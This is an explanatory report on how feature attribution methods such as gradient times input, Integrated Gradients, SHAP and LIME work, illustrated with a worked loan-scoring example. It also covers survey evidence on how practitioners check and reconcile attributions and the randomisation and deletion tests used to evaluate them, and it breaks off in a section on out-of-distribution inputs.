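# How practitioners check and combine feature attributions in machine learning

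## What attribution methods compute

A feature attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each part of a machine learning model's input contributed to one of the model's outputs. The parts, or features, may be the columns of a loan application, the words of a review or the patches of a photograph. The output is a single number, such as a risk score or the probability of the label "dog". Engineers use attributions to debug models, and auditors use them to look for reliance on attributes such as age or race. The common methods explain a trained model's predictions one at a time.

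Attribution is easy for a linear model. If a score is 3a + 2b, then a contributes 3a and b contributes 2b. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that five attribution methods give the same results on linear models. On other models, none of the five can match the change in output from removing every possible group of features, because one number per feature cannot represent the joint effect of two features.

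### A small loan model

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. A lender scores the risk that an applicant will default from three features: missed payments (a), debt (b) and shortness of credit history (c). The formula is

risk = 3a + 4bc + 0.5b

and the applicant has a = b = c = 1, so the score is 3 + 4 + 0.5 = 7.5. Every attribution also needs a baseline, the reference input (or set of inputs) from which it measures contributions. Here the baseline is an applicant with zeros throughout, who scores 0. There are therefore 7.5 points to account for. Three of them plainly belong to missed payments and half a point to debt. The remaining 4 appear only when debt and a short history occur together, and the methods differ in what they do with them.

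### Four methods, step by step

In linear models, practitioners often multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. Gradient times input does the same for a non-linear model, but replaces the coefficient with the slope of the output with respect to that feature. For the loan applicant, the slopes are 3 for a, 4c + 0.5 = 4.5 for b, and 4b = 4 for c. Since every feature equals 1, the scores are (3, 4.5, 4), which sum to 11.5.

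Multiplying each slope by its input can change which feature ranks highest. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model that computes future capital as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, for someone who put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The second has the larger slope, so the next dollar should go there. But the first produced $105,000 of the final sum, and the second only $10,000.

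A slope at one point can also mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the case of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives the feature no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 produced the whole change. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages each feature's slope along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance the feature travelled:

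score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the input, x′ the baseline and α the fraction of the path covered. In the loan model all three features equal α at that point of the path. The slope in debt is then 4α + 0.5, which climbs from 0.5 to 4.5 and averages 2.5. The slope in c is 4α and averages 2, while the slope in a stays at 3. The result is (3, 2.5, 2), and it sums to 7.5. That is no accident: Integrated Gradients scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is off.

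Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to share a payoff among players. In a model, a feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. Calculating it requires a value function, which defines the model's output when only some features are known. The simplest value function sets the unknown features to their baseline values. Three features can be added in six orders. Debt adds 0.5 in the three orders where it comes before short history and 4.5 in the three where it comes after, for an average of 2.5. Short history adds 0 when it comes before debt and 4 when it comes after, for an average of 2. Missed payments always add 3. The scores are again (3, 2.5, 2).

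The work of computing exact Shapley values doubles with each extra feature, because every subset of features needs its own output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) therefore introduced SHAP, a family of tools that estimate Shapley values. It also proved that, among methods that write the output as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values satisfy three properties, one of which is that the scores add up to the output. Users often cite this proof as a reason to trust SHAP. However, the proof takes as given the value function, which assigns an output to each subset of features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes several value functions that produce very different Shapley values for the same prediction.

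Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on the loan model because it only adds and multiplies distinct features. They differ on a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of zeros and inputs of 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the path from baseline to input. Shapley values split the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

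LIME works by imitation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps:

1. Represent the input as a set of on/off switches, for instance one per word or one per image patch.
2. Generate many variants with some switches off, and run the model on each.
3. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ a width that the user sets.
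4. Fit a linear model with a limited number of features to the weighted outputs, and read the scores off its coefficients.

Suppose LIME is fitted to all eight variants of the loan applicant, with "off" meaning zero and all three features allowed in the fit. If σ is large enough that the variants count equally, the coefficients are (3, 2.5, 2), which match the Shapley answer. Reducing σ until only the applicant and the three variants with one feature off carry any weight changes the coefficients to (3, 4.5, 4), which match the gradient answer.

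| Method | Missed payments (a) | Debt (b) | Short history (c) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 4.5 | 4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| LIME, very wide neighbourhood | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| LIME, very narrow neighbourhood | 3 | 4.5 | 4 | 11.5 |

### Why both answers are correct

All of these rows are arithmetically correct. The 4.5 for debt is how much the risk score would fall, from 7.5 to 3, if debt alone went to zero. A long credit history alone would lower the score by 4. Either change removes the same 4 points, so the scores sum to 11.5, which is 7.5 with the shared 4 counted twice. Slope and removal match exactly here because the score is linear in each feature separately; on a curved model the match would be approximate. The list (3, 2.5, 2) sums to 7.5 because it splits the shared 4 points equally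 between debt and credit history.

Missed payments rank last in (3, 4.5, 4) and first in (3, 2.5, 2). An applicant who can change only one thing should use the first list and pay down debt. A bank that wants to break the score into parts that add up needs the second, but would mislead the applicant by presenting it as advice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls this disagreement without error and cites evidence that attribution methods often disagree on real models too.

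A purely linear model, 3a + 2.5b + 2c, would give this applicant the same score and the same Shapley values as the lender's model. But clearing the debt would cut the risk by 2.5 points under the linear model and by 4.5 under the lender's. Someone who sees only the score and the Shapley values cannot tell which model produced them. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more generally that common explanations of single predictions are uninformative unless one can assume something about the model, such as that it is simple.

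### The choices behind a score

The first choice is which output to explain. A classifier usually computes an unbounded score, the logit, and then converts it to a probability. Ribeiro and colleagues fit LIME to the probability. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a linear model fits logits more naturally, but its coefficients are then further removed from the final decision. If the lender put 7.5 through the standard logistic function, the probability of default would be about 0.9994, where the curve is nearly flat. Gradient times input on that probability would give every feature less than 0.003. The features would keep their ranking, but a reader might well conclude that none of them mattered much.

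The choice of baseline has the most visible effect. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who also has one unit of debt, but no missed payments and a long history. That person scores 0.5, which leaves 7 points to explain, and both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients now give (3, 0, 4). Debt gets zero because both people have the same amount. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with no signal and a near-zero output, such as a black image. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tables of personal data seldom have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the logic of the attribution.

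Testing does not settle the choice of baseline either. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which concerns networks that model physical fields such as heat, warns that attributions under different baselines need not correlate. Yet its measure of faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what the model does, hardly changed between a zero baseline and a mean baseline. The paper scored each baseline against its own reference values, so both could score well while describing different contrasts.

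LIME's width σ defines a neighbourhood, the set of nearby inputs on which a method examines the model. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) rewrote eight methods, including all four described above (with Kernel SHAP standing for Shapley values), as linear fits to the model that differ only in their neighbourhood and in how they measure error. For instance, Integrated Gradients becomes gradient times input when its path shrinks to the last point before the input. They also proved that any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood has, in some other neighbourhood, an error at least as large as the distance between the model and the nearest simple model. It is therefore futile to look for a best method without specifying the neighbourhood.

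Finally, someone decides what counts as one feature. If the lender merges debt and credit history into a single "credit profile", that feature gets 4.5 Shapley points, which hides the dispute over how to divide the shared 4. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested such decisions on models that predict income or public health coverage from US census data. In one case, replacing exact age with 12 age bands moved age from the most important feature to the fifth, even though the classifier stayed the same. Across their experiments, age moved by as many as 20 ranks, and merging certain racial categories brought the importance of race close to zero. A lender worried about a discrimination claim could make such changes on purpose, and each would look like routine data preparation. When a program splits a categorical feature into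 several yes/no columns, Hwang and colleagues add the columns' scores to get the feature's total.

### When one feature copies another

Experts disagree about which value function is right. One option fills in unknown features from a fixed baseline. An interventional value function draws the unknown features from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features' values, and averages the model's output. A conditional value function averages only over cases that match the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the last two agree only when the features are independent.

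Suppose a model uses only x1, so that f = x1, in a dataset where x2 is always an exact copy of x1. Both features average 0, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. Under both the interventional and conditional rules, the output is 0 when neither feature is known and 1 when x1 or both are known. The rules differ when only x2 is known. The interventional rule averages over x1 values from the whole dataset, which gives 0. The conditional rule averages only over cases where x2 = 1, in which x1 is also 1, so it gives 1. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can become known gives interventional Shapley values of (1, 0). The conditional values are (0.5, 0.5), because whichever feature becomes known first accounts for the whole change in output.

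Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, worked through a version of this case and concluded that the conditional rule is a mistake. They argue that an attribution is about a program, and changing one input to a program does not change the others. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional rule and used the interventional rule as a convenient approximation, but Janzing and colleagues consider the interventional rule correct.

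Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in real data. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten features, but the conditional rule still gave those seven non-zero scores. An auditor who relied on these scores could wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature it ignores. Conditional scores are also hard to estimate well. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values, a conditional rule that looks only for exact matches gives all ten features equal scores.

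The argument for the conditional rule is that a model can depend on a feature indirectly. If a lender drops race from its model but keeps proxies for it, interventional scores for race are necessarily zero. The interventional rule also requires running the model on feature combinations that never occur, such as x1 = 1 with x2 = 0, where the model's behaviour may be arbitrary. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that both approaches are seriously flawed, the conditional one because it requires a further model of how the features relate.

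In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. On loans from the LendingClub website, they set hypothetical applicants' highest-scoring features to the average, one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster when the interventional scores chose the features. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional scores recovered more of the 40. The loan result is weaker evidence than it looks, because for a linear model the interventional score is the coefficient times the distance from the average, which is exactly what the test measures. The gene result is more informative, but it may also be due to the type of model, which picks one gene from a correlated group and drops the rest. When Chen and colleagues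 switched to a type that keeps correlated genes together, the model itself spread weight across them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) similarly recommends interventional values for understanding a model's formula and conditional values for understanding what information the model depends on.

### Three meanings of "right"

When someone asks whether an explanation is right, the question may be about the model, about the world or about the person reading it.

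A model is a piece of software, so researchers can largely settle by experiment whether an attribution is faithful to it. A deletion test removes features in order of their scores and records how the output changes. A randomisation test scrambles the model's weights or its training labels and checks that the attribution changes too. Researchers can also test attributions on models they have built to work in a known way. For the copied feature, (1, 0) is the faithful attribution if the question is which input the program reads.

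Human judgement is a poor substitute for such tests. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour explanations close to their own expectations, which penalises methods that may reflect the network better. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it matches expectations, whether or not the model works that way. An implausible explanation can also be accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of unseen examples. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. These words have nothing to do with religion, but the explanation was useful because it revealed that the classifier had picked up a quirk of the dataset.

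No test on the model alone can show whether an attribution is true of the world. The loan model adds 4 points when debt is combined with a short credit history. That combination may really lead to default, or the added points may reflect whom the lender approved in the past. Janzing and colleagues state that the inputs cause the program's output, and that this implies nothing about causes outside the computer. The conditional rule does not answer the question either, because a score of 0.5 for the copied feature means that it carries information, which is different from having an effect. The evidence has to come from experiments, other datasets or specialists who know the field.

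Whether an attribution helps a person do a task depends on the person and the task, so testing this requires a trial in which people do the task with and without the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, asked non-experts to use LIME to pick which of two classifiers would work better on new data. The LendingClub experiment resembles such a trial, but its applicants were hypothetical and followed the scores mechanically. A real applicant might misread the list or be unable to change the top-ranked feature.

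## What practitioners report doing

Most of the evidence on how people check attributions comes from small surveys and interview studies. Most participants were already interested in explanation methods. A common complaint in these studies is that people do not know how to tell whether an explanation is right.

### Whom the researchers asked

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed people with direct experience of explanation methods and asked each to describe a recent project. Of the 43 who answered, nine had used only models simple enough to read directly. The main results cover the other 34, of whom 24 worked in academia and six in industry. Respondents could tick several answers to each question, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

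Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, drew more on industry. They held 30-minute interviews with 25 data scientists, recruited by emailing the explainable machine learning groups of three US companies in technology and finance. All 25 used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. A later online study also had 25 participants, of whom 13 were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers and 12 were from industry. Twelve of these 25 had also been interviewed, so the two studies are not independent, although the paper's introduction calls the online participants "another set" of data scientists.

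Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, contacted 94 specialists in natural language processing and interviewed 15 people between December 2023 and September 2024. Their participant list shows ten people from industry and five from universities, but elsewhere they report nine and six.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies handle responsible AI, a term that covers fairness, privacy and safety as well as explanations. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys, with an average of 201 respondents, and only two ran controlled experiments. In one of the larger surveys, Bughin (2024) questioned more than 1,000 executives in the United States and Europe and found that companies struggle to put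 published guidelines into practice. The executives' answers are useful evidence about company policy but poor evidence of how engineers check SHAP scores.

### Choosing a method

Feature attribution was the most common kind of explanation in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues. Of the 34 respondents, 24 (70.6%) used it, and together they named 16 attribution techniques. Ten respondents used the next most common kind, explanations in terms of human concepts. In the interviews by Dhaini and colleagues, eight of the 15 specialists mentioned SHAP, seven mentioned LIME, and six mentioned a gradient-based method such as Integrated Gradients.

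Survey respondents mostly gave practical reasons for choosing a method. Of the 34, 18 (52.9%) picked one because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 (47.1%) because it was popular. Only ten (29.4%) cited rigorous research and testing. Convenience can be a sensible reason, since a well-maintained package is less likely to contain bugs, and some of the specialists Dhaini and colleagues interviewed complained about poorly maintained ones. But an engineer who picks a method for its convenience may also accept its default settings. In the loan example, LIME's default width would determine the score for debt before the engineer had decided which question to ask. Nine respondents said it was unclear how to choose a method's parameters, and eight did not know which method to choose.

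Many practitioners use more than one method to understand the same prediction. In the interviews by Krishna and colleagues, 22 of the 25 data scientists said they almost always do this. Some of the language specialists also used other techniques alongside SHAP or LIME, mostly to get a different type of explanation or to compare results.

### Checking the result

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked how respondents had evaluated the correctness of their explanations. The answers were as follows.

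| Answer | Share of 34 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks relevant to the problem domain | 38.2% | 13 |
| Used a clear quantitative metric | 35.3% | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% | 4 |
| Did not check, but expected them to be correct because they matched expectations | 14.7% | 5 |
| Did not check, and was not sure they were correct | 8.8% | 3 |

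The last two rows make up the 23.5% who, in the paper's summary, either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Moshkovitz and colleagues call this figure alarming, but the first two rows are hardly more reassuring, because comparing an attribution with expert knowledge tests its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Both lists in the loan example describe the model correctly, yet a credit officer who believes that missed payments are the best predictor of default would approve (3, 2.5, 2), where missed payments rank first, and reject (3, 4.5, 4), where they rank last.

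The second row is ambiguous. In research papers, a "sanity check" on an attribution often means a randomisation test, but the survey used the term more loosely, for a check relevant to the respondent's problem domain. Many respondents may have only looked for absurd results. About a third chose the third row, which is the most likely to include deletion tests and other experiments on the model. The published totals do not show which metrics they used.

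The counts also don't show which checks people combined. The first four rows contain 44 ticks. If the eight people in the last two rows ticked nothing else, the other 26 averaged about 1.7 checks each, so at least some used more than one. It would be useful to know whether those who consulted experts also ran a metric, because a metric could catch plausible but unfaithful attributions that an expert would accept.

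Asked about difficulties, 15 respondents (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same number found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users. Thirteen had trouble fitting the methods into their existing work, and ten lacked computing power or data. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that practitioners ignore the available metrics because nobody has shown that these metrics matter for real work. They may be right, but the survey did not ask why respondents avoided metrics, and not knowing how to use them would explain the result equally well.

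The specialists whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations to be faithful and simple, so the low rate of testing is probably not due to indifference. Some cited a lack of agreed metrics, and others a lack of benchmarks for comparing methods' outputs. They also wanted more datasets in which people have marked the words that justify each label. Such datasets are expensive to produce and would help less than the specialists hoped, because they too test only plausibility.

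Expert comparison also has practical limits. One example from the interviews was an engineer trying to interpret attributions for a model that reads medical texts. Without medical training, the engineer cannot tell whether the highlighted words make sense and may disregard the explanation.

Researchers report more testing than practitioners do. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. They answered 25 of the questions by hand and agreed with the model on 88% of them. The model's classifications showed that 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness. Only 11% claimed to include a user study, which is close to the practitioners' 11.8%. The papers cover all kinds of explanation, and only 18% were mainly about feature attribution.

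### When two methods disagree

Anyone who runs several methods on the same prediction is likely to see them conflict. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 (84%) had often encountered some form of disagreement. They judged disagreement by which features ranked highest, usually the top five to ten, and by the order and sign of those features, rather than by raw scores, which 24 of the 25 considered not directly comparable across methods. One described two explanations of a refused loan, in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other. In this report's loan example, the two lists agree on the signs but disagree on the order.

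The online study examined how people choose between such explanations. Krishna and colleagues trained a neural network on data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The network used seven input features, including age, race and the number of prior crimes. Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts, and each pair showed how two methods explained the same prediction. The researchers picked cases where the methods conflicted strongly. Participants said how much the two charts agreed. Those who saw any disagreement then said which chart they would rely on, or answered "it depends", and explained why.

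Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- **Theory or recency (33%).** Participants considered one method inherently better, because of the mathematics behind it, its stability or the date of the paper that introduced it.
- **Intuition (32%).** One chart matched their idea of what ought to matter for reoffending.
- **Habit (23%).** They regarded LIME and SHAP as the right methods for tabular data, and often gave no other reason.

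Participants from industry more often gave theory as their reason (42%, against 25% of academics), while academics relied more on intuition (40% against 26%). The methods' reputations seem to have mattered a good deal. Participants chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient times input in only 7.0%.

None of the three reasons involves a test of the model, and a participant could have given the first and third before seeing the charts. Choosing by intuition can also lead a reviewer to miss a real problem. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might be a sign of bias in the data. If a model does depend on those two features, a reviewer who discards that chart because it looks wrong is discarding accurate evidence. The participants had only the charts and a short description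 of each method, so they could not have run a deletion test.

Participants chose "It depends" 38% of the time, and some of their reasons were better than those for choosing one explanation. Some participants wanted to see the feature values and the model's final prediction, or would have asked a domain expert. One would have combined the two explanations. Another said the choice depended on the purpose, because one method compared the defendant with a baseline individual and the other described the model's behaviour near this one case. The two lists in the loan example differ in much the same way.

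Krishna and colleagues also asked participants what they do in their own work. The answers are the source of a widely repeated figure, that 86% of practitioners either use ad hoc rules to resolve disagreements or are unsure how to resolve them. The paper describes this as 86% of respondents in the online study, but it is 12 of the 14 people who said they encountered disagreement. Of the study's 25 participants, 20 had used explanation methods in their work, and 19 of those answered the questions about disagreement. Among the 14 who encountered it, seven relied on personal rules, such as "picking their favorite algorithm" or preferring whatever had a well-documented package. Five had no clear way of resolving the conflict, and two proposed to measure faithfulness.

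The 86% is therefore 12 people out of 14. Even if those 14 had been a random sample of practitioners, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 98%. The result is good evidence that ad hoc choices are common among people like these, but not enough to estimate the share precisely. Of the five who said they did not encounter disagreement, three added that they had not really paid attention to the issue.

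### Formal processes, informal checks

Deng and colleagues describe a more encouraging trend. In studies published before 2022, employees often improvised their explainability work with little guidance or support from their companies, but studies since 2023 more often describe this work as planned and repeatable. In one, practitioners in German industry reported formal requirements for explanations, which came from regulators, clients and internal policies. Companies also use internal audits to assess transparency, and engineers now adapt SHAP and LIME output to highlight the features that matter most to a particular audience.

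This is compatible with the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, because a company can require an explanation for every decision without requiring anyone to test it. Tailoring the output to an audience makes it easier to read but does not show that the scores are faithful. Deng and colleagues report that people still misread the explanations. They cite Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious model behaviour. Deng and colleagues find the same pattern in studies from 2023 to 2025. Technical staff also often lack training in presenting SHAP or LIME results to managers and compliance officers.

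### What self-reports can show

Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer their survey. The other studies have similar problems. Krishna and colleagues recruited through groups devoted to explainable machine learning, whose members are likely to use several methods. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 specialists, but only 14 showed interest in an interview, and a fifteenth came through a referral. The industry review also has limited geographic coverage, as only nine of its 161 studies included participants from Asia.

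This kind of selection almost certainly inflates the figures for how many people use attributions. Its effect on the figures for checking is harder to guess. People with a special interest in explanations should know more about testing them than the average engineer, which suggests that ordinary practice is worse than the survey results indicate. But specialists may also be more aware of what they do not know. An engineer who has never heard of a randomisation test might look briefly at a chart, count that as a sanity check and report no difficulty.

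Small interview studies are better at showing what practices exist than how common they are. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), which draws on 20 interviews, cites research that similar studies often stop finding new themes after 9 to 17 interviews. Dhaini and colleagues reached the point where they stopped finding new themes, which gives some assurance that their list of difficulties is reasonably complete for the sort of people they interviewed. A figure such as 11 out of 15 is still not a reliable estimate for practitioners in general, and they warn readers not to generalise from their percentages. Their interviews are also becoming dated, because most of the projects involved classification and the specialists considered their usual methods impractical for large language models.

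The two studies that covered satisfaction seem to contradict each other. In the survey, 26 of 34 respondents said that explanation methods had helped them significantly or moderately. In the interviews, 11 of 15 specialists said that the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. The difference in questions probably explains part of the gap, since a method can help its users and still not be sufficient for their goals.

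People may also misjudge how much explanations help them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports on 3,735 interactions between people and an AI system, in which explanations consistently raised analysts' confidence but did not improve their performance. An analyst in that position could honestly answer "helped significantly" on a survey. Self-reports are more reliable for facts such as which package someone installed or whether they ran a user study.

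### Evidence from published models

Reviewing published papers is a way round the problem, because they show what researchers wrote at the time. In *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery*, Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 studies of models that combine several kinds of molecular data to sort breast cancers into subtypes. Fifty-nine of the studies used supervised models, which learn to predict known labels. Of those 59, 22 used an attribution or another measure of feature importance, most often SHAP.

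Only one of the 59 studies explicitly tested whether its explanations were stable, faithful or robust. Explanations are stable if their scores change little when, for instance, researchers retrain the model on a different part of the data. Twenty-five studies reported a plausibility check, usually pathway enrichment, which tests whether the top-ranked genes belong to known biological pathways more often than chance would predict. Two studies also examined the selected biology in an outside dataset.

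These counts have limits too. Pilodiya and colleagues credited only checks that a paper explicitly reported, so they may have missed tests that researchers ran but left out. The field is also narrow, and 62 of the 70 studies used the same public collection of tumours. Still, one study in 59 is far below the third of survey respondents who said they had used a metric. The survey may have attracted unusually careful people, or its respondents may have defined "metric" more broadly than Pilodiya and colleagues would.

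The breast cancer models also show how little a plausibility check can prove. In 57 of the 59 supervised studies, the model predicted subtypes that laboratories define by the activity of 50 specific genes. All 57 models received gene activity as an input, and no paper reported removing those genes or their close stand-ins. A model could therefore do well partly by recomputing the label. Its attribution would then rank well-known breast cancer genes at the top and could easily pass an enrichment test, even if the model had learned nothing new about the disease.

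## Testing an attribution against the model

Anyone who can run a model can test an attribution by experiment. Randomisation tests scramble the model, deletion and insertion tests change the input, remove-and-retrain tests change the training data, and stability tests repeat the attribution under slightly different conditions. These tests measure different things, so the same attribution often passes one and fails another.

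### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared attributions of photographs with the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines and uses no model at all. Some of the attributions looked strikingly similar to it, so looking at an attribution is a poor way to check that it depends on the model. Their randomisation test has four steps:

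1. Compute the attribution e of one input on the trained model.
2. Replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer from the output down.
3. Compute the attribution ê of the same input on the scrambled model.
4. Measure the similarity q = ρ(e, ê), where ρ may be a rank correlation. A low value is a pass.

A second version of the test shuffles the training labels and retrains the model, which then memorises the data without learning any real relationship. If the explanation of a CT scan stays the same after the model is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it does not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

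Suppose that random weights turn the loan formula into −a + 0.5bc + 2b. The applicant's Shapley values change from (3, 2.5, 2) to (−1, 2.25, 0.25). Their rank correlation is −0.5, so the attribution passes. An attribution that merely copied the applicant's feature values would give (1, 1, 1) both times and fail. But many researchers drop the signs before comparing. Without the minus sign, missed payments move up from last place to second, and the correlation becomes +0.5.

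Adebayo and colleagues saw the same effect in image classifiers. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers, but only when they kept the signs of the attributions. The plain gradient passed the test. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, hardly changed however much of the network they scrambled. They concluded that methods that fail this test cannot help with debugging.

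Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the failures were partly due to the choice of images. A handwritten digit on a blank background is the only thing to highlight, so even a random network may highlight it. They therefore built tasks with several objects, including one where each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop passed this test because it highlighted only the espresso on the trained network but both halves on a random one. The evidence is mostly example images, but it shows that the task can cause a failure.

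Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more problems. First, an attribution made of noise gets an excellent score, because two sets of random numbers don't resemble each other. This favors noisy methods such as the plain gradient. Second, scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, and a faithful attribution will give the lake low values before and after scrambling.

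Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried two repairs. One averages each attribution over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing. The other scrambles the whole model and measures how much more disordered the scores become:

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

where ξ is the entropy of the scores' histogram. Averaging narrowed the largest gap between methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network. On the entropy version, no method came out ahead consistently across datasets and models.

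The choice of similarity measure is also still a problem, because different measures can give conflicting results on the same test. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), an image classifier's built-in attributions kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after scrambling, an apparent failure by that measure, but the overlap between the top 10% of image patches fell to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of a network and got a rank correlation of about 1.00 for one method, while an image-similarity index called SSIM fell to about 0.5. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues' finding that such scores can stay deceptively high.

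The test therefore works well for rejecting methods but poorly for ranking them. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, calls passing the test necessary but not sufficient, and recommends several random runs in case two attributions are similar by chance. Other sensible precautions are to scramble every layer, keep the attributions' signs, report more than one similarity measure, and confirm that the model's output has changed, since otherwise the attribution need not change either.

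### Deleting and inserting features

After k removals, a deletion test records the output

D(k) = f(x with its k highest-scoring features set to the baseline)

A deletion test replaces features with a baseline value, starting with those the attribution ranks highest, and plots the model's output as they are removed. If the attribution identifies the features that matter, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores features in the same order, so a large area is better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) credits both curves to Petsiuk and colleagues (2018).

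For the loan applicant, the Shapley values rank missed payments first, then debt, then short history. Removing the features in that order lowers the risk score from 7.5 to 4.5, then to 0, where it stays after the third removal. The trapezoid rule, which averages the scores at the two ends of each step, gives an area under the curve of 6 + 2.25 + 0 = 8.25. Gradient times input ranks debt first, then short history, then missed payments. Removing the features in this order lowers the score from 7.5 to 3, leaves it at 3, then lowers it to 0, for an area of 5.25 + 3 + 1.5 = 9.75.

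Shapley values do better on the area, but gradient times input does better on the first removal, with a drop of 4.5 compared with 3. Gradient times input removes debt first, which also takes away the shared 4 points, so removing short history next has no effect and the area is larger.

| Test | Shapley order (a, b, c) | Gradient order (b, c, a) | Average of all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 8.25 | 9.75 | 8.58 |
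| Drop after the first removal (higher is better) | 3 | 4.5 | 3.83 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 10.25 | 8.75 | 8.58 |
| Score with only the top feature kept (higher is better) | 3 | 0.5 | 1.17 |

The best order for deletion is debt, missed payments, short history, with an area of 6.75. Neither method produces it, and it ranks fifth of six on insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. The result is 2 for the Shapley order and −1 for the gradient order, and it averages 0 over random orders.

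A good area does not prove that an attribution is based on the right comparison. When the lender compared the applicant with someone who also had one unit of debt, the Shapley values were (3, 0, 4), which rank short history first, missed payments second and debt last. Replacing the features with zeros in that order gives an area of 7.75. This is lower, and therefore better, than the 8.25 for the Shapley values computed with a baseline of zeros.

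These areas also depend only on the order of the scores, so scores of (300, 2, 1) would give the same areas as (3, 2.5, 2).

### Inputs the model has never seen

The main objection to deletion tests is that they run the model on inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out. The same objection applies to interventional Shapley values, which also run the model on such inputs.

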